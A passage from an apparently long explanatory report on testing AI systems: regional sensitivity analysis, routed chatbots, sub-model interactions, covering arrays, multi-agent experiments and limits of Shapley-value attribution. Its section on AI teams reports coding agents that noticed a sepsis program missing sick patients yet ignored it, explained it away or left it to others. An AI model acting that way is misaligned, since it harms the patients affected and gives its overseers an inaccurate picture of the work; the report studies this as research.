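where w is the full range of the factor and R the full range of the output. Slice n has width w_n, and R_n is the range of the output when factor i stays inside that slice and all the other factors vary freely. For y = 2a + b, with a and b between 0 and 1, the output has a range of 3. Confining a to either half of its range reduces this to 2, so its index with two slices is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. Confining b reduces it only to 2.5, so its index is 1/6.

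Unlike Sobol' indices, the method needs no assumption about how often each input occurs. But it calculates the ranges by passing whole intervals through the model's formula, which requires white-box access. A tester without the formula has to estimate each range from sampled outputs. When Ochnio and de Angelis tried this on a small neural network with 16 varying parameters, using up to 800 samples per slice, parameters with no effect appeared to matter. This is probably because samples from a single slice rarely include the extreme outputs, so the slice's output range looks narrower than it is. Ochnio and de Angelis advise against the black-box version for more than five inputs.

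Other methods look for suitable regions instead of dividing each factor's range evenly. *Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models* (Tohidian, Hill and colleagues) searches for neighbourhoods around a chosen input where a model behaves stably, and measures feature importance there. *GRANITE* (2026) offers a regional framework for finding agreement among feature-based explanations. These explanations disagree partly because they divide interactions between factors differently, a source of disagreement that disappears in regions where the factors' effects simply add up.

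*Sensitivity Based Model Agnostic Scalable Explanations of Deep Learning* (Aggarwal, Cogan and Periwal, 2025) adapts Morris's method to the neighbourhood of one input. The method, SensX, first widens the neighbourhood until the median output stops changing much. It then follows Morris's paths from the original input to random end points in that neighbourhood and ranks the features by μ*.

One of the problems used to test SensX has ten features, the tenth of which lies near either 3 or −3. When it is near 3, features one to four determine the correct label, and when it is near −3, features five to eight do. A single global ranking would mix these two groups of features. SensX picks out the relevant features for each input, and its median accuracy was up to 52% higher than that of SHAP, a widely used explanation method based on Shapley values. The ranking for one input may not apply to the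 next, so a tester still has to sample inputs with the tenth feature near each value.

### Neural networks and routers

Many neural networks are piecewise-defined functions because of the units they contain. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once we know which units are passing numbers on, the rest of the calculation is linear. The network that Ochnio and de Angelis studied takes one number, t, and works out as

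y = 5 − 13 max(0, −t − 1) − 5 max(0, −t) + 5 max(0, t − 2) + 13 max(0, t − 3).

Its graph has five straight pieces. The slope is 18 below t = −1, 5 from t = −1 to t = 0, 0 from t = 0 to t = 2, 5 from t = 2 to t = 3, and 18 above t = 3.

A tester with only black-box access can reconstruct such a function piece by piece. Inputs of 2.2 and 2.8 give outputs of 6 and 9, which lie on the line 5t − 5. Inputs of 3.5 and 4 give 19 and 28, which lie on the line 18t − 44. The lines meet at t = 3, which must be the boundary if no other piece lies between these two pieces. With two well-placed queries per piece, the tester can recover all five pieces in ten queries.

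This becomes impractical for larger networks. A tester needs d + 1 queries to recover the rule for one piece of a network with d inputs. Aggarwal and colleagues tested an image classifier with 150,528 inputs, which would need 150,529 queries per piece. Even a network with ten inputs and a single layer of 100 ReLUs can have up to about 19 trillion pieces.

Most large language models are not piecewise linear, because they use smoother units and multiply internal values together, but their text still changes in jumps. If a model always picks the most likely word, a small change in its input affects the text only if it makes a different word the most likely, after which the rest of the reply may be quite different.

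Products that choose among several models add boundaries of their own. If a router r sends each input x to one of two models, the whole system is

f(x) = h1(x) if r(x) = 1, and f(x) = h2(x) if r(x) = 2.

Any factor that affects the router's choice can then interact with every factor that the two models treat differently, as length did with legal threats. *QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) describes a business chatbot of this kind, called System Q. A fast and a slow language model process each query in parallel, and a selection step then chooses a fast path for simple queries and a slow path for others. On the slow path, the system searches company data, ranks the results and writes an answer.

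Nilayam and Nayak compared 24,693 pairs of System Q runs, with the same input for both runs in each pair. The system branched differently in 25.1% of the pairs, even though the researchers had set the language models to be as repeatable as possible. A chain of models and search steps with no branches showed no such differences. An outside tester who repeats a message to System Q may therefore unknowingly average over two paths. Response times might help to tell the paths apart, but a log of the path taken is much better evidence.

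### Changing one sub-model and holding the others fixed

When the system has several parts, a tester can also change the output of one sub-model and let the rest run normally. In the shop example, the tester might alter the policy passage that the search tool returns, keep the customer's message the same, and see how the reply changes. To do this, the tester needs a record of the outputs passed between sub-models and usually has to be able to overwrite them. The tester therefore has more than black-box access to the system, even if each sub-model remains a black box.

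Nilayam and Nayak measure the sensitivity of each connection as the average of

(change in the later part's output) / (change in the earlier part's output),

when only the earlier part's output differs. A ratio above 1 means that the later part amplifies changes, and one below 1 means that it dampens them. To estimate the effect along a chain, they multiply the ratios of its connections. In System P, another business chatbot, this came within about 4% of the effect they measured directly for two chains.

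The averages obscure two kinds of behaviour. In System P, the ratio between a part that rewrites the user's query and the part that searches for documents averaged 1.13, which suggests slight amplification, but the median was only 0.65. On the two connections with averages above 1, more than half of the changes shrank, while 12% to 23% grew by more than 50%, some of them about sevenfold. Some of the large changes occurred when a one-word difference in the query led the search to return different documents.

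A small change can also switch the system to another path. In one typical sequence, a moderate change to the query grew during the search but changed the planning part's output by only about 0.01, on a scale where 1 is a complete change. That output included a category that determined the next step, so the system still took a different path. A tester who looked only at the size of the change would have dismissed it.

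Nilayam and Nayak estimated that System P could change path once the rewritten query differed by about 0.25. They had few data for differences below 0.4, so the true threshold may be lower. They note that the sensitivities hold only near the system's current operating conditions, and that testers should measure them again after a large change to a prompt, a model or the search index.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) uses similar reasoning for systems of several AI agents. Let x be a list of the changes in all the agents' outputs, and s the direct effect of an initial disturbance. A matrix W describes how changes in one agent's output affect the agents that read it. Then x = s + Wx, and if the longest chain has L connections,

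x = (I + W + W² + … + W^L) s.

Here I is the identity matrix, so the first term is the direct effect, the second is the effect after one connection, and so on. If a writing agent doubles any change in the search results and a checking agent halves any change in the draft, the final change is as large as the original. The formula assumes that the same agents run in the same order, so W no longer describes the system if the disturbance sends a message down another path.

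Testers can also disturb the input to the whole system and record what happens in each part. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) did this in *SETA* for a railway vision system, in which a detector finds objects and passes some of them to five classifiers, such as one that reads speed signs. They added simulated fog, snow and blur to the images and checked whether each part's output stayed consistent. The detector was particularly vulnerable to fog. An end-to-end test could have detected failures but not located them, and separate tests of the parts would have missed errors that pass from one to another. Chowdhury and D'Souza warn that the first part to fail a check may not be the cause, because the checks may have missed a subtle earlier error. Their statistics also assume that the effects of different disturbances are independent, which may be false when the parts depend closely on one another.

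Some chains contain modules that a tester can reach only through an outside company's interface, with no view of what passes between them. Aggarwal, Cogan and Periwal (2026) apply their method, SensX, to such systems by treating the entire chain as one black box. They tested a chain that analyses gene activity in images of tissue, and found that it relied on grid patterns left by an earlier processing step and was biased towards lightly stained areas. Tests of the final model on clean inputs might never have revealed the reliance on grid patterns. SensX varies only the inputs to the whole chain and does not hold any module fixed, so it can show that the chain relies on a grid pattern, but finding the module responsible takes knowledge of how the chain works or access to its intermediate outputs.

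### Unknown boundaries, unsampled regions and joint changes

How much a regional analysis reveals depends on how the tester divides the inputs. If the tester had divided the shop's messages by language instead of length, and both languages had the same mix of short and long messages, the effect of a legal threat would have averaged zero in each language. The analysis would have looked more thorough than a global average but been equally misleading.

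A tester may also never sample a region. To check that sensitivity methods recognise irrelevant parameters, Ochnio and de Angelis added a unit to their network that contributes 20 max(0, t − 9), then tested inputs from −2 to 4. Both their method and Sobol' indices gave the unit a sensitivity of zero, which is correct within that range. At t = 12, however, the unit raises the output from 172 to 232. Only two of the five classifiers ran in Chowdhury and D'Souza's railway experiments, so those experiments provide no evidence about how the other three would behave.

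If one message in 10,000 falls inside a region, a tester would need about 20 million random messages to collect the 2,000 that the shop's test used for each region. A tester who knows the router's rules can write those 2,000 messages directly.

Sensitivities that are correct within every region can still miss jumps in the output at the boundaries. In the three-region function above, moving x1 from −0.1 to 0.1 while x2 stays at zero raises the output by 7.8. Using only the slopes on either side, a tester would predict a change between −1.2 and 0.8, because the slopes don't include the jump between the two rules. To predict the change correctly, the tester must also know where the boundary is and what the output is on each side of it.

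Changing one sub-model at a time is one-at-a-time analysis with sub-models as the factors, so it also misses joint effects. Suppose an update to the shop's language model makes it promise forbidden refunds in 5% of its replies, but the second filter catches them all. Testing the new model with the working filter shows no harm to customers. Neither does testing the old model with a broken filter, because the old model makes no such promises. Only a test that combines the new model with the broken filter would show that 5% of the replies customers receive promise a forbidden refund.

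## Failures that appear only when sub-models are combined

The shop's new model and its broken filter harm customers only when combined, so a tester who changes one at a time finds nothing wrong. Researchers have found similar failures in working systems, including one that captioned photographs.

### An image-captioning system

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied a system with three sub-models. A detector listed words for what it found in a photograph, with a confidence score for each. A language model, which had no access to the photograph, turned the words into 500 likely sentences. A ranker then compared the sentences with the photograph and chose one.

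For one photograph of a cake, the captioning system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although the photograph showed no blender. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57. The language model had generated the implausible sentence but ranked it only 108th out of 500. The ranker then chose this sentence despite the doubtful word, though *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) notes that none of the top-scored sentences was particularly good. Improving any one of the three components might have prevented the mistake, so it makes little sense to attribute it to just one of them.

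In another case, correcting a mistake made the caption worse. The system's original caption described a teddy bear sitting on a computer, but there was no computer in the picture. After people corrected the detector's list of words, the new caption described a person in glasses holding the bear, although there was no person in the picture either. The corrected list gave more weight to "glasses", and the language model assigned a low probability to a bear wearing glasses, so it added a person wearing them to the caption.

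To find out which improvements would help most, Nushi and colleagues paid crowd workers to correct each sub-model's output for 1,000 photographs. They fed the corrections back into the system, let the later sub-models run as usual, and asked workers to rate the captions. Like other tests that change one sub-model at a time, this method requires more than black-box access.

| Sub-model corrected | Satisfactory captions |
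|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers wrongly expected the detector to matter more than the ranker. The sub-models also interact, but an analyst who saw only the average gains might miss this, because the separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the joint gain of 29.1. Correcting the ranker alone could not have produced satisfactory captions for more than 80.8% of the photographs, because the ten sentences it could choose from in the experiment included no satisfactory one for the rest. The system passed that limit only when the earlier sub-models gave the ranker better sentences.

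Some results also got worse, which the average does not show. Correcting the detector made the captions more accurate, but their ratings for language and common sense fell slightly. Correcting only its verbs lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. That difference is seven photographs and could be chance, but it may also have arisen because the language model sometimes wrote nonsense, such as "A woman holding an office", when given a correct list of activities.

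### Errors that cancel

Repairing one sub-model can make the whole system fail. For example, sub-model A should pass on a number unchanged, but by mistake it adds 1. Developers train sub-model B on A's output and reward it when the final answer is right, so B learns to subtract 1. If the input is 5, A outputs 6 and B returns the correct answer, 5. If developers then repair A without retraining B, A outputs 5 and B returns 4.

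| Sub-model A | Sub-model B | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 | Subtracts 1 | 5 |
| Repaired | Subtracts 1 | 4 |
| Adds 1 | Repaired | 6 |
| Repaired | Repaired | 5 |

Making either repair alone creates an error of 1, and making both creates none. In the notation for two on/off factors, the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. A developer who tries one repair at a time and keeps only those that improve the final answer will reject both.

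In this example, tests of the whole system show no fault, although separate tests of A and B show that both are always wrong. If another company supplies A and corrects it in an update, the correction makes the whole system start to fail. Retraining B on A's new output would solve the problem, provided someone knows that A has changed.

### Missing specifications

Kästner and colleagues attribute these difficulties to the lack of a specification, a statement of the correct output for each input. They compare the captioning system with a program that calculates taxes. One part works out the taxpayer's income, another the deductions, and a third writes the tax return. If the deductions are wrong because the income was wrong, the bug is in the income part, since the deductions part handled the figure it received correctly. Fixing one part may expose a bug further along that the old bug had hidden,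 but the programmer can still use the specification to locate it.

Developers use machine learning to produce captions because nobody can write such a statement for a good caption. Without a specification, even B in the example above is hard to judge. B is faulty if it is meant to pass on the number it receives, but correct if it is meant to turn A's actual output into the right answer.

Developers instead report how often a learned model is right, and such figures are hard to combine. Suppose three sub-models each give a good output for 95% of inputs, and the final result is good only when all three outputs are. The system then succeeds on 85% of inputs if the sub-models all fail on different inputs, and on up to 95% if they fail on the same ones, as many redundant programs do. If a later sub-model can compensate for an earlier one's mistakes, the system may do better than 95%. It may do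 worse than 85% if the developers measured each sub-model on inputs unlike those it receives from the others.

The contrast with ordinary software is only partial, as Kästner and colleagues acknowledge. Programmers have dealt with weak specifications for decades, and they use the term feature interaction for unexpected behaviour that arises when separately developed features run together. In telephone networks, call forwarding and call waiting were both triggered by the same call to a busy line. In the blogging software WordPress, one add-on replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a forecast and another turns ":]" into a smiling face. Each add-on works as its author intended, but if the second runs first, it turns the end of the weather code into a face, and the forecast never appears.

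Checking every combination in advance soon becomes impractical. Baidu's self-driving software Apollo contained 18 learned models, which form 153 pairs and 816 groups of three. Kästner and colleagues therefore recommend designing for interactions that nobody has foreseen. For instance, if several parts of a car propose different speeds, a fixed rule can choose the lowest. The researchers also suggest testing whether a part still does its job in the complete system, whatever else is running. A test that looks for a forecast on the finished page would catch the WordPress fault, and whoever writes it doesn't need to know about the other add-on.

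### The same dispute about climate models

Climate scientists also build large models out of sub-models, such as those for the atmosphere, the oceans and cloud formation. *Holism, Entrenchment, and the Future of Climate Model Pluralism* (Lenhard and Winsberg, 2010) argues that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to work out how much each sub-model contributes to the whole model's successes and failures. The paper calls this confirmation holism, because evidence then supports or undermines only the model as a whole.

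O'Loughlin (2023) examines their reasons in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*. The sub-models influence one another throughout the simulation, so scientists cannot simply inspect the finished output of each, as Nushi and colleagues did. Programmers also add kludges, improvised patches that improve the model as it stands at the time. These become hard to remove because later parts depend on them. The shop could also create a kludge. Suppose its search tool returns an old policy that allows refunds for 60 days when the real limit is 30, and someone adds an instruction to the prompt to subtract 30 days from the limit. When a colleague later corrects the policy page, the chatbot starts refusing every refund.

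Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, extended the argument to simulation models in general. Modellers tune a sub-model by adjusting its settings until the whole model fits the data, and the adjusted settings may then compensate for errors elsewhere. Lenhard considers tuning and kludges to some extent inevitable. In the draft, he claimed that modularity, the separation of a model into independent parts, "degenerates" as a result, but he weakened this to "tends to degenerate" in the journal version.

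Newman (2015), in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, instead blames the modellers, arguing that complex models are hard to understand because their developers neglected good software engineering. On this account, they took on technical debt, meaning shortcuts that save work now and create more later, and confirmation holism is one result. This is a good reply for kludges, since a careful team would have corrected the shop's policy page and left the prompt alone. It works less well for tuning and machine learning. Sub-model B learned to subtract 1 because its developers trained it to get the final answer right, and tidier code would not have prevented that.

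O'Loughlin objects that scientists do trace errors to sub-models. At the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, a climate model produced surface temperatures that were too high when scientists gave it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and identified the cloud components as the main cause. Lenhard and Winsberg could answer that the clouds caused the error only in combination with everything else, so nobody can say whether they account for 50% of it or 100%. The example of A and B suggests that both sides are partly right. There is no uniquely correct way to divide the blame between two errors that cancel, but a developer can still find out what happens after each repair, which is usually what they need to know. The climate scientists could do this because they could change their model's parts, which a tester with only black-box access cannot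 do.

### How many factors real failures involve

Failures that depend on several conditions at once are a smaller problem if they usually need only two or three. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted the conditions each failure required in 329 error reports from a NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data, and compared the results with earlier surveys. A 2010 guide by Kuhn and colleagues for NIST adds further surveys. The table gives the share of failures that needed no more than the stated number of conditions.

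| Factors | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The guide's main text gives 67% instead of 68% for single factors in the NASA system. Testing every pair of settings would have exposed nearly all the medical failures, but only 62% of those in network security and 53% of those in an aircraft collision-avoidance system where researchers had planted the errors. The most complex failures in the aircraft system needed five factors.

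The figures are approximate. The medical survey covered 342 recalls of devices with software, but only 109 of the reports contained enough detail to count the conditions. Some browser and server reports did not make clear which conditions mattered, so the researchers counted cautiously and may have overestimated the number of the most complex failures.

More seriously, people report only the failures they encounter. A failure that requires 12 unusual conditions at once may not occur in years of use, and no survey would then include it. The NIST guide also suggests that, as developers fix the simple failures, those that remain may depend on more factors. Exhaustive testing avoids this bias, and NIST cites several studies in which testing all combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing found. But exhaustive testing is possible only when the input space is small,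 so these studies cannot show whether the same is true of large systems.

### Covering arrays

If failures involve only a few factors, testers can find them with a small number of tests, because each test tries many small combinations at once. Three on/off switches have eight possible settings, but the following four tests include every on/off combination for each pair of switches.

| Test | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 |
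|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

The four rows form a covering array for pairs, meaning that any two columns contain off-off, off-on, on-off and on-on. No row has all three switches on, so the array would miss a failure that needs all three.

The 13 tests, chosen from the 1,024 possible settings of ten switches, cover every three-way combination in the same way. Ten switches form 120 groups of three, each with eight possible settings. A test covers one setting of every group, so at least eight tests are needed. Some overlap between tests is unavoidable, so the array has more than eight. The tests are certain to expose any failure that depends on three switches or fewer, but they would expose the ten-switch refund failure only if they happened to include the all-on setting.

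For n factors with v values each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of t factors grows roughly as v^t × log n. The number of tests therefore rises slowly as factors are added, but steeply as the combinations to be covered get larger. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo give the example of a device with 20 inputs that each take ten values. It has 10^20 possible settings, but about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of four inputs. Covering every combination of six would take at least a million.

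### Whether the surveys apply to learned systems

Covering arrays require each factor to have a short list of values. When an input is continuous, testers divide its range into classes and assume that the program treats all values in a class alike. Testers can find the boundary between classes in a line of code such as "if pressure < 10", but nobody knows where the boundaries are in a neural network that processes photographs or text.

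The surveys' results may also reflect the way people write programs. Kuhn and colleagues examined 7,685 conditions that decide what aircraft software does next, and found that 74% involved one variable and 94% involved one or two, although the longest involved 19. If conditions in programs seldom involve more than a few variables, failures should seldom depend on more than a few either. A single unit in a neural network may combine thousands of numbers, so this explanation gives no reason to expect simple triggers there.

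Some direct evidence comes from Wan and Wang's experiments, in which covering arrays for pairs missed more than 40% of the questions on which the two Qwen models could fail. Those experiments varied only four factors, so they cannot show whether covering combinations of six would be enough for a learned system. Butler and colleagues found mostly simple interactions among words, but they studied ordinary text, so their results are weak evidence about planted triggers.

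Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo add that the method may be less effective for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events. That describes most chatbots, and even more so AI agents, which take many actions in a row and respond to one another.

### Teams of agents with a shared goal

A team of agents can behave differently from any one of its members, even when they all run on the same model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. They made this comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually running each model and arrangement about 30 times.

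In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told that the program should treat at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so a program that meets the first goal must treat at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which mattered more.

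The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than a single agent's did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents wrote a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. So neither testing a single agent nor testing the team on the other task would have predicted how the team would behave.

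A program that treats fewer patients also costs less, so a lower score does not mean the teams were incompetent. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as the standard, on the grounds that it reflects how a fully informed and aligned decision-maker would weigh the two goals.

The researchers attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Coders in teams tested their own modules but were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data. When they noticed that it was missing sick patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. In a statistical analysis of the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers controlled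 for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

That analysis depends on labels from another Claude model, which had access to each run's outcome when it read the transcripts. The researchers required it to support its labels with quotations, but the outcomes may still have influenced them. The explanation also fitted the news task less well. In that task, these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

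Having the coders review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to give one coder the job of enforcing them, with permission to change anyone's code. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents. On the news task, it worked for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

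### Agents that serve different people

Agents may also interact because their users want the same thing, such as an appointment at a busy clinic. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, built 77 scenarios of this kind in four settings. In each scenario, they compared a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone, with a team in which each person had their own agent. Only some teams could exchange messages.

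In the first setting, four to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The table shows the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result.

| Model | Coordinator | Team with messages | Team without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Larger teams had more agents that never did anything. Among Sonnet 5 agents that could exchange messages, 66% took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did so in teams of 16. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size. Testing only teams of four would have given little warning of how poorly larger teams performed.

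Exchanging messages did not always help. In a fully booked clinic, agents had to find urgent patients an appointment in time and rebook the patients they displaced. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without direct messages and in 69.5% with them, although both kinds of team could read shared notes about patients. New instructions, which included a rule to offer patients only same-day visits, raised the success rate of teams with messages from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator had succeeded in 84.3% of cases, though the same instructions might have helped it too.

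Paliskara and colleagues designed the scenarios to make people's requests conflict, so these percentages do not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. The coordinator also had an advantage in some scenarios because it received everyone's information directly. But missing information explains only part of the difference. In the clinic scenarios where a patient's details arrived over several calls, the Opus 5 agent handling the case already had all the relevant facts in 57% of the failures.

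In another setting, personal assistants placed a group order or booked a trip, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request had been sent to the agent that completed the purchase in 94% to 99% of cases. But the software delivered messages between an agent's turns, and the agent had received the request before paying in only 47% to 67% of cases. Agents that had received it honoured it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for those that had not.

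Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed cases. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 45.5% of reruns with no changes, which shows how much chance affects a single run. Letting only a leader pay barely changed the rate (47.4%), but it rose to 73.1% when the software blocked payment until the agent had read all its messages. A tester who examined one agent at a time, with every message already delivered, could not have found this fault, because it depended on when the messages arrived.

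## Behavioural experiments on AI systems and what they say about mechanism

When Paliskara and colleagues blocked payment until an agent had read its messages, more agents honoured their users' special requests. This showed, without examining the agents' internals, that the timing of messages had caused some of the failures. Many internal designs can produce the same behaviour, but a well-chosen experiment can rule out some explanations and support others.

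### Separating a cause from a correlate

Suppose the shop's records show that its chatbot makes most of its forbidden promises to customers who threaten legal action, and that these customers also tend to write long messages. The records alone may not show whether the threat or the length matters. A tester can find out by sending the chatbot long and short messages, each with and without a threat.

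Déletang and colleagues applied this reasoning to simple agents that had learned by trial and error to move around a grid and collect rewards. The analyst could not look inside an agent but could change its surroundings and run it again.

In one example, an agent enters a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of the left or right arm. The floor is either grass or sand, and in the standard maze each floor type always goes with the same pill location. Agent A trained only in standard mazes, while agent B trained with every combination of floor and location. Both nearly always found the pill in the standard maze, so watching them there could not reveal any difference. The researchers then varied the pill location and floor type independently. Each cell in the table gives the results for the two pill locations or the two floors.

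| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the pill in the standard maze | 99.6%, 98.7% | 99.6%, 99.6% |
| Finds the pill when its location is random | 53.6%, 47.3% | 99.6%, 99.6% |
| Takes the arm that goes with the floor when the floor is random | 99.6%, 98.7% | 51.5%, 49.7% |

Agent A had learned to follow the floor, and agent B to follow the pill. The calculation behind the first two rows shows how observing a pill on the left differs from putting one there. Let T be the arm the agent takes, R the location of the pill and F the floor. Then

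P(T = left | R = left) = Σ P(T = left | F, R = left) × P(F | R = left),

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ P(T = left | F, R = left) × P(F).

Both sums run over the two floors, and "do" means the experimenter sets the value. In the standard maze, a pill on the left always comes with the same floor, so that floor has all the weight in the first sum. In the second sum, where the experimenter places the pill, each floor has weight ½. Agent A goes left almost every time on one floor and almost never on the other, so the second sum is close to ½ × 1 + ½ × 0, or 50%.

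Another experiment tested memory in a wide corridor, where a tile at the start showed which way to turn at the far end. The agents could see only one tile around themselves, so they soon lost sight of this cue. An agent with an internal memory and an agent without one both turned the correct way at least 97.7% of the time. The researchers suspected that an agent could manage without a memory by immediately moving to one side and following the nearest wall. To test this, they pushed each agent across to the opposite wall after three steps. The agent with a memory still turned the correct way 99.6% of the time. The other agent did so only 10.7% of the time after one cue and 0.4% after the other, because it had been using its position as a record of the cue.

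### Where the hypotheses come from

Moving the pill showed that agent A was not following it, but did not show what the agent followed instead. The researchers had to think of the floor as a possible cue, which was easy in a maze with only two visible features. Déletang and colleagues say the main difficulty with their method is coming up with the right hypotheses and experiments, and that this may be harder still for language models.

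A third example shows what can happen if the list of hypotheses is incomplete. A red agent and a blue agent step left or right at the same moment. One, the leader, chooses at random, and the other usually copies it. The analyst has to work out which is which. Observation alone leaves the odds at 50:50. If the analyst forces the red agent to the left and the blue agent goes right, the probability that blue is the leader rises to 82%. If blue goes left, it falls to 36%.

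This calculation assumes that one of the two agents is the leader. If both instead follow a signal the analyst cannot see, forcing the red agent to move would have no effect on the blue one, just as if blue were the leader. More trials would then make the analyst more confident in the false conclusion that blue leads.

### Methods from psychology

Psychologists have long studied another black box, the human mind. In 1868, Franciscus Donders used response times to separate stages of thought. Suppose someone takes 200 milliseconds to press a button when a light comes on, and 285 milliseconds when they must choose the button that matches the light's colour. The extra 85 milliseconds is an estimate of the time needed to recognise the colour and choose, provided the added task leaves the other stages unchanged.

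Taylor and Taylor (2020), in *Artificial cognition*, propose studying AI systems with behavioural experiments. Even with full access, they note, a person could not read all the parameters of some image-recognition networks in 50 years. Their main criticism of explainable AI research is that researchers seldom state a causal hypothesis in advance and then try to refute it. If a bank's AI rejects a loan application, they argue, the applicant deserves a causal explanation that has survived attempts to refute it, not just a list of low scores that may be related to the decision.

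Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for Model Science*, also want researchers to learn from the history of psychology. They compare today's benchmarks, which score models on standard sets of questions, with behaviourism, which studied stimulus and response and avoided claims about what happened in between. Benchmarks can fail to show that a model is right for the wrong reason. For example, some models that scored well at detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays were often responding to signs of a particular hospital, such as medical devices in the image. Biecek and colleagues therefore want researchers to study individual models in depth, including their internal workings.

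The comparison is a stronger objection to scoring models without hypotheses than to behavioural experiments. When psychologists abandoned behaviourism in the 1950s, they still relied mostly on what people did in experiments, but they began to propose internal processes and test them. George Miller, for instance, inferred limits on short-term memory from how much people could recall. The X-ray models resemble agent A, and an experimenter who suspected that they relied on medical devices in the pictures could have tested this by editing the devices out and running the models again.

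### Shapley values

Feature attribution methods reduce the need to guess which features matter. They change many parts of an input automatically and give each part a score for its contribution to the output. Many use Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a payoff among players who earned it together.

Take the chatbot that makes forbidden promises in reply to 40% of French messages about old orders and to no other messages. To explain the 40% rate, start with an English message about a new order and introduce the two features one at a time. If French comes first, it adds nothing, and the old order then adds 40 points. If the old order comes first, it adds nothing, and French adds 40. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders, which here is 20 points for each feature. In symbols, the value for French is

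½[f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)] + ½[f(1, 1) − f(0, 1)],

where the first number in each pair is 1 for French and the second is 1 for an old order.

The two values add up to the 40 points they are meant to explain, but other rules would give the same values.

| Rule | Rate with French only | Rate with old order only | Rate with both | Shapley value of each | Drop if the customer switches to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
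| Both features needed | 0% | 0% | 40% | 20 points | 40 points |
| Effects add up | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 20 points |
| Either feature enough | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20 points | 0 points |

Someone who sees only the Shapley values cannot tell whether translating the message into English would eliminate the failures, halve them or make no difference.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem affects every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over a baseline set of comparison inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP, which uses Shapley values,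 meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity along a path from the baseline to the input.

An example with one feature shows how such scores can mislead. Suppose a chatbot's failure rate depends only on the age of the order, the baseline contains all ages from 0 to 100 days equally, and the rate for a 50-day-old order is 20%. With only one feature, completeness fixes its score at 20% minus the average rate. The average is 20%, and the score therefore zero, under each of these rules:

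- The rate is 20% at every age.
- The rate rises steadily from 0% for a new order to 40% at 100 days.
- The rate falls steadily from 40% for a new order to 0% at 100 days.

A score of zero therefore does not show that age is irrelevant, nor does it show whether the rate would be higher or lower for a slightly older order. The reverse problem occurs if the rate is 20% between 40 and 60 days and zero at all other ages. The average is then 4% and the score is 16 points, although this rule is identical to the first near 50 days.

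The proof works in the same way. It keeps the model's behaviour fixed near the input and changes it further away until the score takes any desired value. Suppose a user wants to use the score to decide between two possible behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling. Let the sensitivity be the chance of detecting the second behaviour, and the specificity the chance of not reporting it when the model has the first, each taken for the worst-case model. The theorem states that

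specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin achieves the same, with ½ for each.

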